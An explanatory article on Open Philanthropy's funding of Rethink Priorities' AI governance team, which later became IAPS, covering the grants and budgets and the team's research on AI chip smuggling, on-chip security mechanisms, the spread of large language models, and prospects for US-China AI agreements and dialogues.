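# Open Philanthropy's funding of Rethink Priorities' AI Governance and Strategy team

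## What Open Philanthropy paid Rethink Priorities for AI governance work, 2021–2023

Between 2021 and 2023, the American grantmaker Open Philanthropy paid Rethink Priorities, a nonprofit research group, $3,797,695 for work on AI governance through one contract and three grants. AI governance means the laws, standards, company practices and international agreements that shape how people build and use AI. The money helped Rethink Priorities set up an AI Governance and Strategy team, which studied AI chips, China, AI companies and US regulation. In 2023 the team took the name Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS).

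Open Philanthropy, which was renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025, got most of its money from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. It has described its historical role as finding enough outstanding giving opportunities to meet the spending targets of Good Ventures, the couple's foundation. Open Philanthropy used the word "recommended" on its grant pages because it chose the grants and Good Ventures normally paid for them.

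Marcus A. Davis and Peter Wildeford founded Rethink Priorities in 2018. Its readers and clients came largely from effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good with limited money. Its early work was on subjects other than AI. Rethink Priorities (2021) reported that 61% of that year's staff time went to animal welfare and 23% to longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future, such as by preventing human extinction, is a key moral priority.

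### Why the funder wanted research

Longtermism was also Open Philanthropy's reason for caring about AI. In *Our AI governance grantmaking so far*, a post from the winter of 2020–21, it said it was concerned with "transformative AI", meaning software that changes the world's course at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. It wanted to make good outcomes from such software more likely and, above all, to lower the risk of catastrophe.

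Open Philanthropy did not know what to push for, because it was unsure whether reaching some goals would be good or bad, a problem it called sign uncertainty. Tighter regulation in the United States and Europe might reduce catastrophic risk, or it might let states with lower safety standards take the lead. Faster AI development might bring economic growth that makes politics less zero-sum, but it might also leave less time to prepare.

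It gave the example of a $1 million grant with a 40% chance of producing 100 units of some social benefit and a 60% chance of doing nothing. The grant's expected value is 40 units, or $25,000 per unit. If the chance of success stays at 40% but there is also a 20% chance of doing 100 units of harm, the expected value falls to (0.4 × 100) − (0.2 × 100) = 20 units, or $50,000 per unit. A funder willing to back many failures for the sake of a few large successes can absorb grants that achieve nothing far more easily than grants that do harm.

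Research that shows whether a policy would help or harm is worth funding before the policy itself. Open Philanthropy put research into which intermediate goals would help first among the kinds of work it funded. It admitted that it had no concrete list of such goals because its expectations were still changing. It also thought that few people in AI governance shared its focus on transformative AI. About half a year later, it hired Rethink Priorities.

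### The four payments

The first payment was a contract for $612,185, which Open Philanthropy dates to July 2021. Luke Muehlhauser was the grant investigator, the staff member who examines a proposed award. The contract paid for research projects on AI governance, and Open Philanthropy expected the results to help inform its AI policy grantmaking. Rethink Priorities staff reviewed that description before Open Philanthropy published it. Open Philanthropy revised the amount to $612,185 in March 2022 and did not publish the earlier figure or a reason for the change.

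Open Philanthropy also made the largest of the four payments in March 2022, a grant of $2,728,319 over two years. It described the grant's aim as expanding Rethink Priorities' research on topics related to AI governance. The grant makes up 72% of the four-payment total.

Two smaller grants followed. One, of $302,390, paid for an in-person workshop that Open Philanthropy said would bring together professionals working on AI governance. The grant supported building up the people and networks that a young field needs, a category of spending Open Philanthropy had set out in its earlier post, rather than research. A grant aggregator dates the grant to April 2023, but neither Open Philanthropy nor Good Ventures has confirmed the date.

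The other grant, of $154,801, supported AI governance research that Open Philanthropy described as focused on hardware security features. Good Ventures gives April 2023 as the award date. The grant appears to have supported the team's work on security features built into AI chips. This work is part of compute governance, which means influencing AI development by controlling or monitoring the chips and data centres it needs.

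| Payment | Award date | Amount | Length | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contract | July 2021 | $612,185 | Not stated | Research projects to help inform Open Philanthropy's AI policy grantmaking |
| Grant | March 2022 | $2,728,319 | Two years | Expanding Rethink Priorities' AI governance research |
| Grant | April 2023 (aggregator's date) | $302,390 | Not stated | In-person workshop for AI governance professionals |
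| Grant | April 2023 | $154,801 | Not stated | AI governance research, with a focus on hardware security features |
| **Total** | | **$3,797,695** | | |

The total excludes money for separate projects that Rethink Priorities supported as a fiscal sponsor, which means it legally hosted them, received their money and was responsible for them. One of these in 2023 was Epoch, which forecasts the development of AI. Good Ventures lists $6,922,565 for Epoch in April 2023, far more than all four payments to the AI governance team combined. Counting all AI funding connected with Rethink Priorities would therefore give a much larger total, most of it unrelated to the team that became IAPS.

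### A contract for the funder, then a grant for the group

Under a research contract, the client agrees the questions and acts on the answers. A grant to expand a grantee's research supports a programme with its own purposes and readers, who may not include the funder. A report that was never made public could therefore have been good value under the 2021 contract if it helped Open Philanthropy choose better grants. It would be a poorer return on the 2022 grant if the aim was to influence anyone else.

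In its review of 2023, Rethink Priorities said that a little over half of its research was not publicly accessible, because of client confidentiality or because staff had no time to prepare it for publication. That figure covers the whole organization, and there is no separate figure for AI.

Rethink Priorities described itself in 2021 as a research institute with its own agenda, a consultancy that takes commissions and a think tank that tries to inform public policy. Its AI work began as consultancy. For 2022, it planned a new team of permanent staff and short-term fellows to work on AI governance "on behalf of Open Philanthropy". It did not define the phrase, but it said elsewhere in the review that it was hiring people to study the governance of transformative AI in order to inform Open Philanthropy's strategy. It also credited its large funders with trusting it to open whole departments,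 including AI governance. For the non-AI part of its longtermist work, by contrast, it planned to work out the research directions itself.

Rethink Priorities' global health team had set a precedent by working mostly on commission. By mid-2023, according to Rethink Priorities, it had completed 23 commissioned reports for five organisations, and Open Philanthropy had ordered 78% of them.

The phrase "on behalf of" dates from November 2021, four months before the large grant, and should not be applied to the whole period. By the summer of 2023, Rethink Priorities was describing the AI team's product as quick research for near-term decisions by governments and AI companies. Those readers are different from a grantmaker's strategy staff, and writing for them fits a grant to expand research better than a contract to inform the client. The team still counted answering Open Philanthropy's questions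 among its achievements.

The grants did not make the team independent either. All four were for AI governance only, whereas general support covers an organisation's overall costs and lets its managers choose the work. Answering questions from the public in November 2021, Rethink Priorities staff said that institutional funders pay "for specific reasons" that do not always match what the wider community wants or needs. They valued an unrestricted dollar at perhaps 1.5 to 2 times a restricted one. In 2023 only a quarter of the group's revenue was unrestricted, and Rethink Priorities acknowledged that relying heavily on a few donors limited the kinds of project it could take on.

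### The size of the money against the size of the group

In 2021 Rethink Priorities had 28 staff and expected to spend about $2.1 million in total. The March 2022 grant was about 30% larger than that budget. Spread evenly over two years, it came to $1.36 million a year, or roughly two-thirds of the 2021 budget. The group had barely begun to work on AI governance. In November 2021 it listed just two researchers under longtermism, Michael Aird and Linch Zhang. Both covered AI governance and one other subject, which was nuclear war for Aird and forecasting for Zhang.

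In 2021, a new researcher cost Rethink Priorities about $130,000 a year on average, including benefits, taxes and operations support. At that rate, the contract would pay for between four and five researcher-years, and the 2022 grant for about 21, or roughly ten researchers for two years. Actual costs will have differed, since managers cost more and prices rose. Still, the grant was large enough to fund a department, whereas the contract covered a few people working on commissioned questions.

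Rethink Priorities says it roughly tripled in size during 2022, and AI was only part of that growth. At the end of 2023, it expected to have 72 permanent staff and to have spent about $11.4 million over the year. It put 23% of its resources that year into AI, which works out at about $2.6 million, more than the whole organisation spent in 2021.

The group's tax filing shows a lower figure of $1.5 million for IAPS in 2023, according to Impala's *Rethink Priorities*, a profile on a data site that reproduces nonprofits' filings. Neither Rethink Priorities nor Impala explains the gap of about $1.1 million, but it does not seem peculiar to AI. By the group's own figures, animal welfare took 29% of its resources, or about $3.3 million, while the filing shows $1.9 million. In both cases the filing's figure is about 57% of the group's own, which looks more like a difference in accounting methods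 than missing money. Rethink Priorities said its percentages spread the cost of the operations team across all research areas, but neither source shows whether the filing does the same.

The choice of figure changes how dependent on Open Philanthropy the team looks. If half of the 2022 grant fell in 2023 and Rethink Priorities spent both of the smaller grants that year, Open Philanthropy's money came to about $1.8 million. That would more than cover the $1.5 million figure, but would leave about $800,000 of the $2.6 million figure for other donors or reserves to cover. The assumption about timing is rough, and Rethink Priorities' remarks on its funders don't settle the question. In 2021 it wrote that large funders often met only 25–50% of its needs in a given area, then clarified in the comments that it meant several applications for which a major grantmaker had given a quarter or a half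 of the sum requested. It did not say whether any of these were for AI governance. Open Philanthropy was the group's largest funder overall in 2023, which is consistent with it funding either all or only part of the team's work.

### Money for other longtermist work

AI governance was one part of Rethink Priorities' work on the long-term future. It also studied the risk of nuclear war and the accuracy of forecasting, and ran a General Longtermism team, later renamed Existential Security. The descriptions of the four payments did not mention any of this.

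The Long-Term Future Fund, which pools donations and makes grants to reduce long-term risks, funded some of that work. It gave Rethink Priorities $70,000 in 2021 for research on global security, forecasting and public communication. The grant appears in the fund's *May 2021* report, among 27 awards totaling about $1.65 million. The AI contract that Open Philanthropy signed a few months later was almost nine times as large as the $70,000 grant.

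Open Philanthropy made other grants to Rethink Priorities in this period, but the known ones belong to different parts of its portfolio. One, under global health and wellbeing, provided $120,000 for a research assistant and research expenses. Two more, totalling $670,000, were for general support and for research on global health and wellbeing. The general support could have helped any team, though Open Philanthropy filed both of these grants under global health. No separate Open Philanthropy grant from 2021–2023 for nuclear risk, forecasting or the General Longtermism team is known. One may exist, particularly if it took the form of a contract, since Open Philanthropy did not usually publish pages for contractor agreements. The earliest known award to mention Existential Security is a $2.1 million grant from Open Philanthropy (2024), which also covered IAPS and several other programmes.

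The 23% for AI understates how much of Rethink Priorities' work concerned AI by 2023, because it leaves out the Existential Security team, which Rethink Priorities counted separately at 10% of its 2023 resources, or about $1.1 million. That team was trying to launch new projects against existential risk, and the examples Rethink Priorities gave were about AI: information security at leading AI companies, helping researchers move into AI safety, and recruiting people into AI policy.

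## The team's research on AI chips and export controls

In mid-2023, two of the AI governance team's 11 staff worked on compute governance. Erich Grunewald studied whether smugglers could get around US limits on selling AI chips to China. Onni Aarne studied security features that could be built into the chips to help enforce such limits.

Chips are easier to control than most of what goes into AI. Code and research ideas spread easily, but developers train the most advanced systems on tens of thousands of specialised chips, which run for months in large data centres. These chips are difficult to make, and their supply chain is tightly controlled (TIME, 2024).

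Export controls forbid the sale of listed goods to listed countries or require a license for it. On 7 October 2022, the United States applied them to advanced AI chips bound for China, along with equipment and materials for making chips. According to *AI chip smuggling into China* (Grunewald and Aird, 2023), the controls covered a chip if it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more, and if its peak operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation, reached 4.8 quadrillion. Nvidia's A100, released in 2020, met both thresholds, and so did its successor, the H100. Nvidia responded with versions for China, the A800 and H800, whose slower connections between chips made them legal to sell there.

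In October 2023 the US Commerce Department dropped the connection-speed test, which brought the A800 and H800 under the controls. It also required licences for exports to many more countries, partly to stop buyers there from passing chips on to China.

### The smuggling forecast

Grunewald and Michael Aird published their report shortly before that change. They asked whether China-linked buyers could smuggle more than 25,000 advanced chips a year into China, a threshold they called somewhat arbitrary. They thought that many chips would be enough to sustain at least one Chinese AI lab, and by one estimate OpenAI had used about the same number of A100s to train GPT-4. They left out chips that Chinese companies installed in data centres abroad and used from China, because that was legal.

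Smugglers would have to buy chips in a third country and then get them into China. Buying looked like the harder step, because very few companies make advanced chips and they probably vet their customers. Smugglers could then label the chips as uncontrolled goods and send them by ordinary air freight. Grunewald and Aird compared 16 countries on factors such as local demand, rule of law, ties to China and port traffic, and identified ten as likely routes: India, Indonesia, Malaysia, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia, Singapore, Taiwan, Thailand, the United Arab Emirates and Vietnam.

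There was little enforcement on these routes. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces the controls, had one export control officer in Singapore, who also covered Indonesia, Malaysia, the Philippines, Thailand and Vietnam.

The report estimated what two smuggling schemes could achieve in 2025. In one, shell companies in several countries would place small orders with Nvidia's distributors. In the other, smugglers would set up cloud computing companies as fronts. These would buy chips in bulk from Nvidia or server makers, keep some running for real customers and ship the rest to China.

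The cloud estimate starts with about two fronts, each buying 8,000 chips a year. Each front sends 80% of its chips to China, and 2% of those get lost on the way:

2 × 8,000 × 0.80 × 0.98 ≈ 12,500 chips

The published median is 14,000, and rounding probably explains the gap. The range for the number of fronts was 0.4 to 14, which has a geometric mean of about 2.4, and using 2.4 instead of 2 gives about 15,000 chips. The other inputs also had wide ranges, with each front buying 1,000 to 60,000 chips and diverting 40% to 99% of them. By the report's central estimate, the fronts would add only about 3% to the cost of each chip, so the expense would be little deterrent.

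The estimate for shell companies is harder to reproduce. It assumes 21 distributors, growing by a factor of 1.7, each with a 60% chance of selling to smugglers. Each distributor sells to three shell companies, which each buy 100 chips a year, and again 2% of the chips go missing. Multiplying these figures gives about 6,300 chips, four times the published median of 1,500. The paper's text doesn't explain the difference, but it links to the code.

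| Estimate for 2025 | Median | 95% interval | Chance of more than 25,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shell companies | 1,500 | 10 to 190,000 | 13% |
| Cloud fronts | 14,000 | 900 to 210,000 | 33% |
| Overall judgement | 5,500 | 150 to 200,000 | About 20% |

The overall judgement also allowed for other suppliers' chips, errors in the models and a general sense that smuggling is harder than it looks, so it was not an average of the two schemes. The 20% follows from the interval if one assumes a lognormal distribution (a bell curve on a logarithmic scale).

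All three estimates assumed that China-linked actors tried to smuggle chips on a large scale and that the United States added no countermeasures against smuggling. Grunewald and Aird said these assumptions made the figures higher than their best guess about what would actually happen. For 2023, they guessed that only hundreds of controlled chips would reach China, with an interval of 25 to 5,000.

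### Countermeasures

The report made six recommendations to US policymakers, two of them with high confidence. One was to increase BIS's budget by around $50 million from $191 million, which was less than the budget of the National Endowment for the Arts. The other was to create a chip registry, where anyone exporting or reselling controlled chips would report their serial numbers, the end user and the building meant to house them. BIS could then check that randomly chosen chips were in the reported building.

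Grunewald and Aird calculated that for a million exported chips, BIS would need to check 500 to be 90% confident that nobody had smuggled 10,000 or more. That looks cautious, because if 1% of the chips were missing, the chance that 500 random checks would all miss them is 0.99^500, or about 0.7%. The confidence would be above 99% if each check worked. The registry and inspections would cost an estimated $10–12 million a year. They would not catch chips that smugglers bought inside the United States and sent straight to China, because those chips would never enter the registry.

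The authors suggested further study of the other four measures: stricter customer checks by exporters, licences for sales to likely transit countries, a joint programme across US agencies, and inspections by Southeast Asian governments. They expected all six measures together to cut the chance of large-scale smuggling from one in five to one in twenty or less, but gave no calculation.

### Building controls into the chip

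A registry might reveal that a chip had reached China, but BIS could do little about it by then. The smuggling report cited Aarne's forthcoming work on hardware as a possible solution. In January 2024, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published that work as *Secure, Governable Chips*, by Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers. Good Ventures lists an Open Philanthropy grant to CNAS of $8.3 million over three years for AI policy work. Judging by its subject and date, the $154,801 hardware grant probably helped pay for Aarne's part.

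The paper sketches a design in which every high-performance data-centre chip carries a hardened security module. The module checks that the chip's software and firmware (the low-level code that runs the hardware) are genuine and up to date. Where the rules require it, the module also checks for an operating licence. The licence is a digital key for that chip, and the manufacturer or a regulator renews it periodically. If a check fails, the module stops the chip from working.

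If BIS learned that a cloud company had shipped its chips to China, the licence issuer could refuse to renew the chips' licences. The chips would stop working when their current licences expired, so smugglers would be buying hardware with a short and uncertain life.

The design would also let a chip's user prove facts about how they had used it. A "trusted execution environment", a protected area of the chip, could produce evidence of how much computation or which dataset a training run used, without exposing sensitive data. A government could use this evidence to check compliance with reporting rules or an international agreement. Fist suggested to Knight (2024), in *Etching AI Controls Into Silicon Could Keep Doomsday at Bay*, that the design might also be used to stop developers from deploying a model until it had scored above a set threshold on a safety evaluation.

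Much of this technology was already in use. Apple uses on-chip mechanisms to keep unauthorised applications off the iPhone, and Google uses them to check remotely that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centres. AMD, Intel and Nvidia also sold chips with many of the necessary features.

These products mostly lacked protection against a well-funded attacker with physical access to the chip. CNAS proposed adding this protection in stages. Chip companies could first put a basic operating licence on exported chips through a firmware update. They could then make the chips tamper-evident, so that any interference left permanent marks for an inspector to find, and later tamper-proof, so that inspections mattered less. It estimated that leading companies would need between 18 months and four years to develop adequate hardware security, and that widespread deployment would take about four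 years more. Someone would also have to track who owned the chips.

### Objections to on-chip mechanisms

Tampering is the main technical problem, since smugglers would have the chips in their own buildings and plenty of time to attack them. The paper proposed testing the mechanisms in low-risk settings first and offering public prizes for finding flaws. Later technical work suggests that its 18-month figure was optimistic. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) warned that an off-switch in firmware, the quickest kind to deploy, could be vulnerable to physical attacks on a single point of failure. It proposed building thousands of small security blocks into each future chip, with every block checking separately for permission to run. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) listed tamper resistance and privacy for chip owners among the open problems.

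On privacy, CNAS argued that on-chip mechanisms don't require secret monitoring or insecure back doors, and that they should mainly apply to data-centre chips. It allowed for limited mechanisms on consumer chips if those chips later came under export controls. This was a real possibility because the October 2023 rule already required companies to notify the government before exporting certain consumer chips useful for AI.

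This addresses spying better than it addresses control. Nvidia later called a built-in kill switch "a permanent flaw beyond user control" and compared it to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake. An operating licence can still let someone else turn the chip off, even if it is public, well protected and has no access to the user's data. Supporters think this power is acceptable with the right issuer and good security, but Nvidia objects to the power itself.

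Foreign buyers might also object and buy elsewhere. The paper argued that on-chip mechanisms could increase sales, because the US government could block particular users instead of whole countries. It proposed that the Commerce Department promise chip companies better access to export markets if they added the security features, for example by relaxing its policy of normally refusing licences for lower-risk customers in China.

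This reply assumes that foreign buyers would accept the features. In 2025, China accused Nvidia of putting back doors into its chips (Schneier, 2025, *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips*), which Nvidia denied. If suspicion of remote control alone can cause such a dispute, an openly advertised licence system could reduce American companies' sales in China even if it worked as designed.

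### Later evidence on smuggling

The 2023 forecast now looks too low. Grunewald and Fist returned to the subject in June 2025 with *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*. According to CNAS's announcement of the paper, they estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled into China in 2024. Even the low end of that range is nearly double the earlier report's median forecast of 5,500 for 2025. The CNAS paper's median estimate was that smuggled chips made up 10% of China's computing capacity for training AI, with a range of 1% to 40%.

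The October 2023 rule may explain part of the forecasting error. Grunewald and Aird had guessed that there would be almost no smuggling of A100s and H100s if China could buy enough A800s and H800s. Within weeks, the United States restricted those substitutes too. Grunewald and Aird had warned that tighter controls would increase the incentive to smuggle, but they made their estimates before the rule was issued.

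Epoch AI, the forecasting group that Rethink Priorities had hosted, has added up allegations of diverted or missing chips. The alleged total by the end of 2025 was equivalent to almost 300,000 H100s, about a quarter of the computing power China is estimated to have imported legally or made itself. Courts have not yet tested most of the allegations, and Epoch AI treats the total as neither a maximum nor a minimum. Its separate estimate of the resale market draws partly on Grunewald and Fist, so it is not a fully independent check on their figures.

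US prosecutors have since brought much larger cases than any the 2023 report could cite. BISI's *AI Chip Smuggling* describes the arrest on 19 March 2026 of Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro, and two colleagues over an alleged $2.5 billion scheme. They allegedly sent servers containing Nvidia chips to China through Taiwan and Southeast Asian countries such as Malaysia, using false documents and dummy equipment to pass audits. Days later, the authorities arrested three people accused of ordering 750 servers, worth about $170 million, and falsely certifying that the servers were not going to China. If each server held eight chips, a common design, the order came to 6,000 chips, more than the 2023 report's median for all of 2025.

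The allegations fit the predicted routes, since Taiwan and Malaysia were both among the ten, but fit the predicted method less well. According to the report, sellers' checks on their customers would be one of the main obstacles to smuggling, and it suggested having US-based staff approve sensitive sales. Neither would help much if the smugglers included a co-founder of the American company selling the servers. The alleged dummy equipment does strengthen the case for checking serial numbers against a registry.

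### Influence on policy

After consulting government and industry experts, Grunewald and Fist sent US policymakers a private memo with their six recommendations. The 2023 report mentions the memo but does not name the recipients or describe any response. Later that October, CNAS (2023) published a version by Grunewald and Fist for policymakers. IAPS's *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* describes this version as building on the team's earlier report and lists four recommendations instead of six.

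Other researchers have taken up the work, including Epoch AI, which used the 2025 estimate. Aarne and two people from the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency helped write *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024), which presents a design for on-chip mechanisms to support international agreements. Tao Burga, an IAPS fellow, wrote another paper on chip security with CNAS researchers, according to IAPS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain*.

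Changes in government policy are harder to credit to the team. The October 2023 rule required licences for more countries, as the smuggling report had recommended, but the report noted that officials had told Nvidia about planned restrictions on some Middle Eastern countries by late August. In the same rule, the Commerce Department requested public comment on on-chip governance, more than two months before the CNAS paper came out. The department was therefore interested in both ideas before the team published on them, though earlier private contact could have contributed.

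The Chip Security Act, a bill still going through Congress in April 2026, resembles another of the team's ideas. It would make companies verify that AI chips stay in authorised locations, according to Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026). Grunewald and Aird had described chips that report their own location as a more severe alternative to a registry. The bill's main requirement is narrower than the CNAS design, because verifying a chip's location does not require a way to switch it off. The similarity does not show that the bill's drafters used the team's research. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* also calls for preventing large-scale smuggling, but many supporters of export controls do, so this does not show the team's influence either.

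Export policy has since partly loosened. On 13 January 2026, BIS replaced its presumption against exporting Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China with case-by-case review, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026). Applicants must certify, among other things, that the exports will not materially delay US orders. By the 2023 report's reasoning, legal access to better chips should reduce the incentive to smuggle. But it could weaken the bargain that CNAS proposed, since chip companies have less reason to build new security features if they can sell to China without them.

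## The team's research on AI strategy, China and international agreements

Before it narrowed its work in mid-2023, the AI governance team put much of its effort into broad strategy. Its researchers studied who would be able to build advanced AI and which goals a funder or government should pursue in response.

### How GPT-3's successors spread

In 2022 Ben Cottier, then a fellow at Rethink Priorities, studied how long other developers took to match GPT-3, the language model OpenAI had published in May 2020. Rethink Priorities published his findings as *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*. He thought how quickly such models spread would affect how many developers could one day build transformative AI, and how far ahead the leader would be.

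Cottier compared nine models, including GPT-3, and estimated what each cost to train, how many people built it and how well it performed. He spent roughly 500 hours on the project and consulted about 30 experts, of whom about 17 had worked on large language models. He left out leaks and espionage because they did not seem to have played a part so far.

DeepMind had a better model, Gopher, within seven months. The first successful attempt to copy GPT-3 took 23 months and came from Meta, which released OPT-175B in May 2022. By then the job had become much cheaper:

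| Cottier's estimate (90% interval) | GPT-3 | OPT-175B |
|---|---|---|
| Computing cost of the final training run | $12 million ($5–33 million) | $1.7 million ($1.5–2.3 million) |
| Total computing cost, including experiments and failures | $49 million ($15–130 million) | $6 million ($4–10 million) |
| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |

Better chips explained part of the fall, since Nvidia's A100 could be up to six times as efficient as the chip OpenAI had used. Even so, computing power was the main obstacle for most developers. Cottier estimated that a typical project spent 16 times as much on it as on salaries, with an interval of 3 to 81.

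Google and DeepMind already had the chips, data and engineers. Cottier thought they lacked only the knowledge that a model like GPT-3 would be so useful, and that they learned this from OpenAI's publications. He guessed that if OpenAI had published nothing, another developer would have taken about six months to make the same discovery. He therefore wanted leading developers to discuss privately which insights to withhold, stop releasing large new datasets and spend more on security. But he thought access to chips was the best thing to limit, which was also the premise of the team's later work on compute governance.

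He also concluded that policy should focus on the people who train models, because using a model costs much less. He estimated that the largest practical deployment of a GPT-3-like model would cost about $2.6 million, or 20% of the cost of developing it. That ratio depends heavily on the developer. The same deployment would be 43% of Meta's total development cost of $6 million, so the argument weakens as training gets cheaper.

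The published summary covers Chinese developers mainly through one model, GLM-130B, which Tsinghua University and the start-up Zhipu.AI announced in August 2022. Cottier judged it probably better than GPT-3, which puts a Chinese team about 27 months behind OpenAI. The summary is inconsistent about whether anyone could download GLM-130B or had to ask permission. Cottier was 85% confident that no university or state laboratory had publicly built such a model without a well-funded company, and the partnership between Tsinghua and Zhipu.AI fitted that wider finding. GLM-130B came out two months before the United States restricted chip exports to China, so it offers no evidence on whether the restrictions worked.

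Cottier acknowledged that many of his estimates spanned a factor of ten and that his cases came from one narrow field. He had only low to medium confidence in his predictions and advice. He gave a 70% chance that Google, DeepMind and OpenAI would publish less, and OpenAI did withhold the size and training data of GPT-4 in March 2023. His forecast did not cover Chinese companies such as DeepSeek, which later released strong models for anyone to download.

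### A survey of the field

Open Philanthropy had admitted that it did not know what to push for, so it commissioned Max Räuker and Michael Aird to survey other people in the field. According to Rethink Priorities' *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance*, they wrote to 229 people in October and November 2022 who they had reason to think were knowledgeable about longtermist AI governance, and 107 (47%) responded.

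Räuker and Aird use "intermediate goal" to mean a goal more specific than "reduce the risk of AI accidents" but broader than a single project. An example from global health is developing a cheaper malaria vaccine. They listed 53 such goals for AI and asked respondents how they would feel about funding going to each. They also asked for each respondent's "theory of victory", a high-level plan by which humanity could get through the arrival of transformative AI safely, and for estimates of when transformative AI would arrive and how likely it was to cause an existential catastrophe.

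The main results are not public, but Rethink Priorities offered a summary to people who requested it and agreed to rules about sharing it. Two other publications by the team mention some findings, without giving a ranking or an average. Oliver Guest, the team's China researcher, observed that many of the measures respondents liked seemed hard to carry out quickly (Guest, 2023, *Risk Awareness Moments (Rams)*). In *International AI safety dialogues*, Guest, Aird and Heide (2023) noted high scores for the good practices they recommended, which included assessing the risks of very capable models before release.

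One critic thought a survey was the wrong method, because finding good intermediate goals takes careful reasoning backwards from the desired outcome. That seems right if the aim was to discover which goals are good. People in a small field can agree and still be wrong, and about half of those invited did not reply. But Open Philanthropy also wanted to avoid harmful grants, and knowing which grants would alarm informed people helps with that.

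OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, just as the survey closed. In the online discussion of *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance*, a member of the team acknowledged that later readers might find odd omissions, because new policy opportunities had since appeared. The team member still considered it a good second-level introduction to the subject and knew of two training programmes that had put it on their reading lists.

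As part of the team's work, Ashwin Acharya and Alex Lintz also organised a 2022 conference for people working on strategy and policy for existential risk from AI, along with some smaller events. They were planning similar events for 2023, the year of Open Philanthropy's workshop grant.

### Could the United States and China agree on limits?

Guest's main strategic study, published as a summary in 2023, considered an agreement under which governments would ban training runs likely to produce powerful AI systems that humans could not control. He called the agreement CHARTS, short for Collaborative Handling of Artificial intelligence Risks with Training Standards. Inspectors and on-chip mechanisms would check compliance, and members might have to deny AI chips to countries outside the agreement. Guest mostly examined how likely such an agreement was, rather than whether it would be a good idea.

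It would require large sacrifices from governments, and Guest thought they would not accept it at the level of concern he saw in early 2023. He called the change that was needed a "risk awareness moment", meaning a point after which a given audience worries so much about extreme risks from AI that extreme measures become possible, though not inevitable. The audience might be a country's policy elite, its public or the heads of AI companies. People in the field already talked about "warning shots", but that phrase suggests a sudden change set off by an AI failure. Guest wanted a term that also covered a slow shift in opinion, or one that began with a book or a speech.

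He gave a 90% chance that CHARTS would need such a moment among policy elites in at least one of the two countries, and a 60% chance that it would need one among the general public in at least one of them. One worried country might be enough, because it could offer the other something in return for joining.

Suppose, then, that elites and the public in both countries have had their risk awareness moment, and that at least ten people in the field are working mainly on getting the agreement. Guest gave a 60% chance that the United States and its allies would settle informally on what they wanted, and a 70% chance that serious negotiations with China would follow:

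0.60 × 0.70 = 0.42, or about 40%

He used "serious" to mean talks that would eventually succeed if no catastrophe came first. To estimate how long they would take, he averaged the negotiating times of five groups of past agreements, three of them about nuclear weapons, and got 4.5 years. He then shortened this to four years, with a 90% interval of two to eight, because he expected frightened governments to negotiate faster.

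One of the five groups, the nuclear safeguards agreements that richer countries signed with the International Atomic Energy Agency, raises the average a lot. Those agreements took 9.4 years on average, and without them the overall average drops to 3.3 years. All five groups include only agreements that countries reached, so only the 40% accounts for the risk that talks fail altogether. Guest got that number by introspection after finding no good historical comparison.

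He did not estimate the time between a risk awareness moment and the point at which an agreement would come too late, so it is unclear whether four years would be enough. An outside researcher later tried to estimate this and put the chance of having enough time at 40% or more.

Guest recommended that about eight of the roughly 100 people then working on longtermist AI governance spend the next two years on international safety agreements, developing proposals and watching for opportunities. A serious effort would need 20 to 30 people, so he thought it made sense only if much of the field joined in. He thought the most valuable preparation was developing ways to monitor the use of AI chips, since CHARTS would be unenforceable without them. Aarne was already working on this.

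The main objection, raised in ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*, is that China may see proposals of this kind as a covert way to contain its rise, and that it is reluctant to offer the transparency on which arms control depends. Guest acknowledged that bargaining could break down over verification. But the objection also weakens his idea that one worried country could win the other's consent by offering something in return, because a government that thinks the deal exists to keep it behind will demand a great deal. Rules against supplying chips to outsiders would do little to reassure China, since the United States was already withholding its best chips from it.

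*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), which reviews existing proposals and recommends a conditional treaty, thanks Guest, among others, for his insights.

### Unofficial diplomacy

Governments that will not negotiate may still let their scientists meet. Such meetings are a form of "Track II" diplomacy, which is informal contact between private citizens of rival countries, who may have links to their governments but speak for themselves. In October 2023, Guest and Aird published advice for people organising Track II meetings about AI safety, together with Fynn Heide of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research group.

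Guest and colleagues had in mind discussions of catastrophic AI accidents among mostly technical experts from at least the United States and China. They recommended that participants try to work out together what is true rather than negotiate. They also recommended letting participants use what they heard, provided they didn't reveal who said it. In their view, organisers should consider inviting people from other countries too, and should meet somewhere like Singapore or Switzerland.

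Much of this came from the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed nuclear weapons, starting in 1957. Pugwash seems to have lost credibility in the United States because it took a lot of money from Cyrus Eaton, whom critics considered too friendly to communism. The report therefore recommended that organisers find non-partisan funders. Its authors admitted they had limited experience of such dialogues, and that the handbooks they drew on mostly concern violent conflicts.

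Experts who meet to discuss safety might teach each other how to build more powerful systems. The report listed this among the possible harms of such meetings, and *Topics for track IIs* (Guest and Williams, 2024) addressed it more fully, noting that some safety techniques also make AI more useful. For instance, training a model on people's ratings of its answers makes it easier to steer, but a rival could use the same method to build a better product or weapon. The paper therefore identified topics that would reveal less, such as lessons from carrying out risk assessments, "red lines" that no developer should cross, and methods for detecting when a system behaves abnormally.

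A careful agenda does not address every objection to dialogue. Guest and Williams acknowledged in a note that American policymakers sometimes complain of having to make concessions to China just to get a dialogue. They did not cover espionage against attendees. According to the 2023 report, Chinese participants were likely to have closer ties to their government than Americans do, which may limit what they can say.

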